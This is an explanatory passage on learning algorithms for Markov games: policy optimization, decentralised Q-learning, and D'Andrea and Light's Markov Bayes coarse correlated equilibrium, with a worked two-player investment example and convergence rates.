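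*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) shows that V-learning and Nash-Q are closely related. In its framework for two-player zero-sum games of fixed length, each iteration updates the policy in every state and then the values. The policy update can be a complete equilibrium solve, as in Nash-Q, or one step of a no-regret method. The main theorem bounds how far the average policy is from a Nash equilibrium in terms of the players' average regret in each state, weighted to match the speed of the value updates. A complete solve is therefore one way to keep regret low, but the theorem does not require it.

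One of the no-regret methods in the paper has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of iterations, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many iterations. For coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum games, the rate is 1/T^{3/4}, and the same improvement takes about 22 times as many. These rates assume known rewards and transition probabilities. In a small two-step test game, completely replacing the old values at every iteration made convergence much slower than updating them gradually, even without sampling noise.

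Decentralised Q-learning, which Muhammed Sayin and colleagues introduced in 2021, covers two-player zero-sum games that continue indefinitely with discounting. Each agent estimates a value for each of its own actions and chooses among them by a smoothed best response, which favours better actions without always choosing the best. In state s, agent i chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q_i(s, a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. An error of 0.02 made an exact solver switch completely between actions worth 0.01 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the same error only lowers the first action's probability from 52.5% to 47.5%.

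The agents update their action values quickly and their state values slowly. Because the state values barely move, each stage game is almost fixed, and the two players' smoothed responses have time to settle near its equilibrium, so the agents solve each game by playing it. The values converge to near the Nash values and get closer as the temperature falls, but a lower temperature also makes the policy more sensitive to errors. In general-sum games, smoothed responses can cycle, so convergence is not guaranteed.

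Without a solver, the designer also cannot set a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Learners in Chicken may end up at TR or BL depending on their first random choices, as can happen with regret matching. Both methods also update each state separately and rely on visiting it often, but a player of a video game may never see the same screen twice. Widely used deep methods such as independent PPO, in which each agent adjusts its own policy by gradient steps, have a similar structure, but these guarantees do not cover training with neural networks.

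### What such learners reach in general

V-learning's guarantee requires a game with a fixed number of steps, and decentralised Q-learning's requires a two-player zero-sum game. D'Andrea and Light study independent learners in discounted general-sum games, where the learners' policies may never converge. They show that the learners reach a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, which describes a distribution of policies.

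A hypothetical mediator draws a set of stationary policies, one per player, from a known distribution, then draws a state according to how often those policies visit it. The players see the state but not the policies. Each player will receive an action drawn from its own policy, but before hearing it may commit to a fixed action for this one step. From the next state onwards, everyone follows the drawn policies. The distribution is an equilibrium if, in every state that can occur, no player gains on average by committing. "Bayes" refers to what the players can infer from the state about which policies the mediator drew.

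D'Andrea and Light give an example with two players who can invest. In a good state, each earns 1 per step, and the good state continues with probability 3/4. In a bad state they earn nothing, but each can pay 1/2 to raise the chance of reaching the good state by 1/3. The discount factor is 4/5. Neither player should invest in the good state. In the bad state, investing is worthwhile exactly when the other player invests less than half the time. The game therefore has three stationary equilibria, which differ in what happens in the bad state: only player 1 invests, only player 2 invests, or each invests with probability 1/2.

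Now suppose the mediator draws one of two pairs of policies with equal probability. In the first pair, player 1 invests in the bad state with probability 2/3 and player 2 never does. In the second, the roles are reversed. Investing is worth 3/26 more to player 1 than not investing under the first pair, and 1/26 less under the second. If player 1 commits to investing, its probability of investing rises from 2/3 to 1 under the first pair, for a gain of 1/26, and from 0 to 1 under the second, for a loss of 1/26, so the two cancel out. If it commits to not investing, it loses 2/26 under the first pair and nothing changes under the second. The same holds for player 2 by symmetry, so the distribution is a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium.

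On average, each player invests 1/3 of the time, which does not match any of the three stationary equilibria. If both players used these averages as fixed policies, each would do better by always investing, because the other invests less than half the time. Correlating their actions in the bad state would not help, because D'Andrea and Light show that only the individual probabilities matter in this game. Learners can therefore have no regret over the whole of training and still not produce a stationary equilibrium that the designer can deploy.

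This equilibrium is also weaker than a stationary one because it rules out gains from changing one action and then returning to the drawn policies, but not gains from a lasting change of policy. If the distribution contains only one set of policies and every state can occur, ruling out one-step gains also rules out gains from lasting changes, so the policies form an ordinary stationary Nash equilibrium. In a game with a single state, the new concept is the same as coarse correlated equilibrium.

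Learners approach the set of these equilibria if, in each state, their regret about their choice of action vanishes and their estimates of what each action is worth under the current policies become accurate. D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard kinds of algorithm achieve this in every finite discounted game, under mild conditions on exploration and step sizes. The first, an actor-critic method, learns values and policies together along a single stretch of play and needs to observe the other players' actions. The second, a policy-gradient method, holds the policies fixed during each episode. The bound on its error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes.

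They also prove a converse: for every Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, some learning algorithm with both properties converges to it. No smaller set of outcomes can therefore describe all such learners. Predicting the outcome more precisely requires further assumptions about the game or the algorithm. For example, when there are many players and each has little influence on the next state, learners come close to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium.
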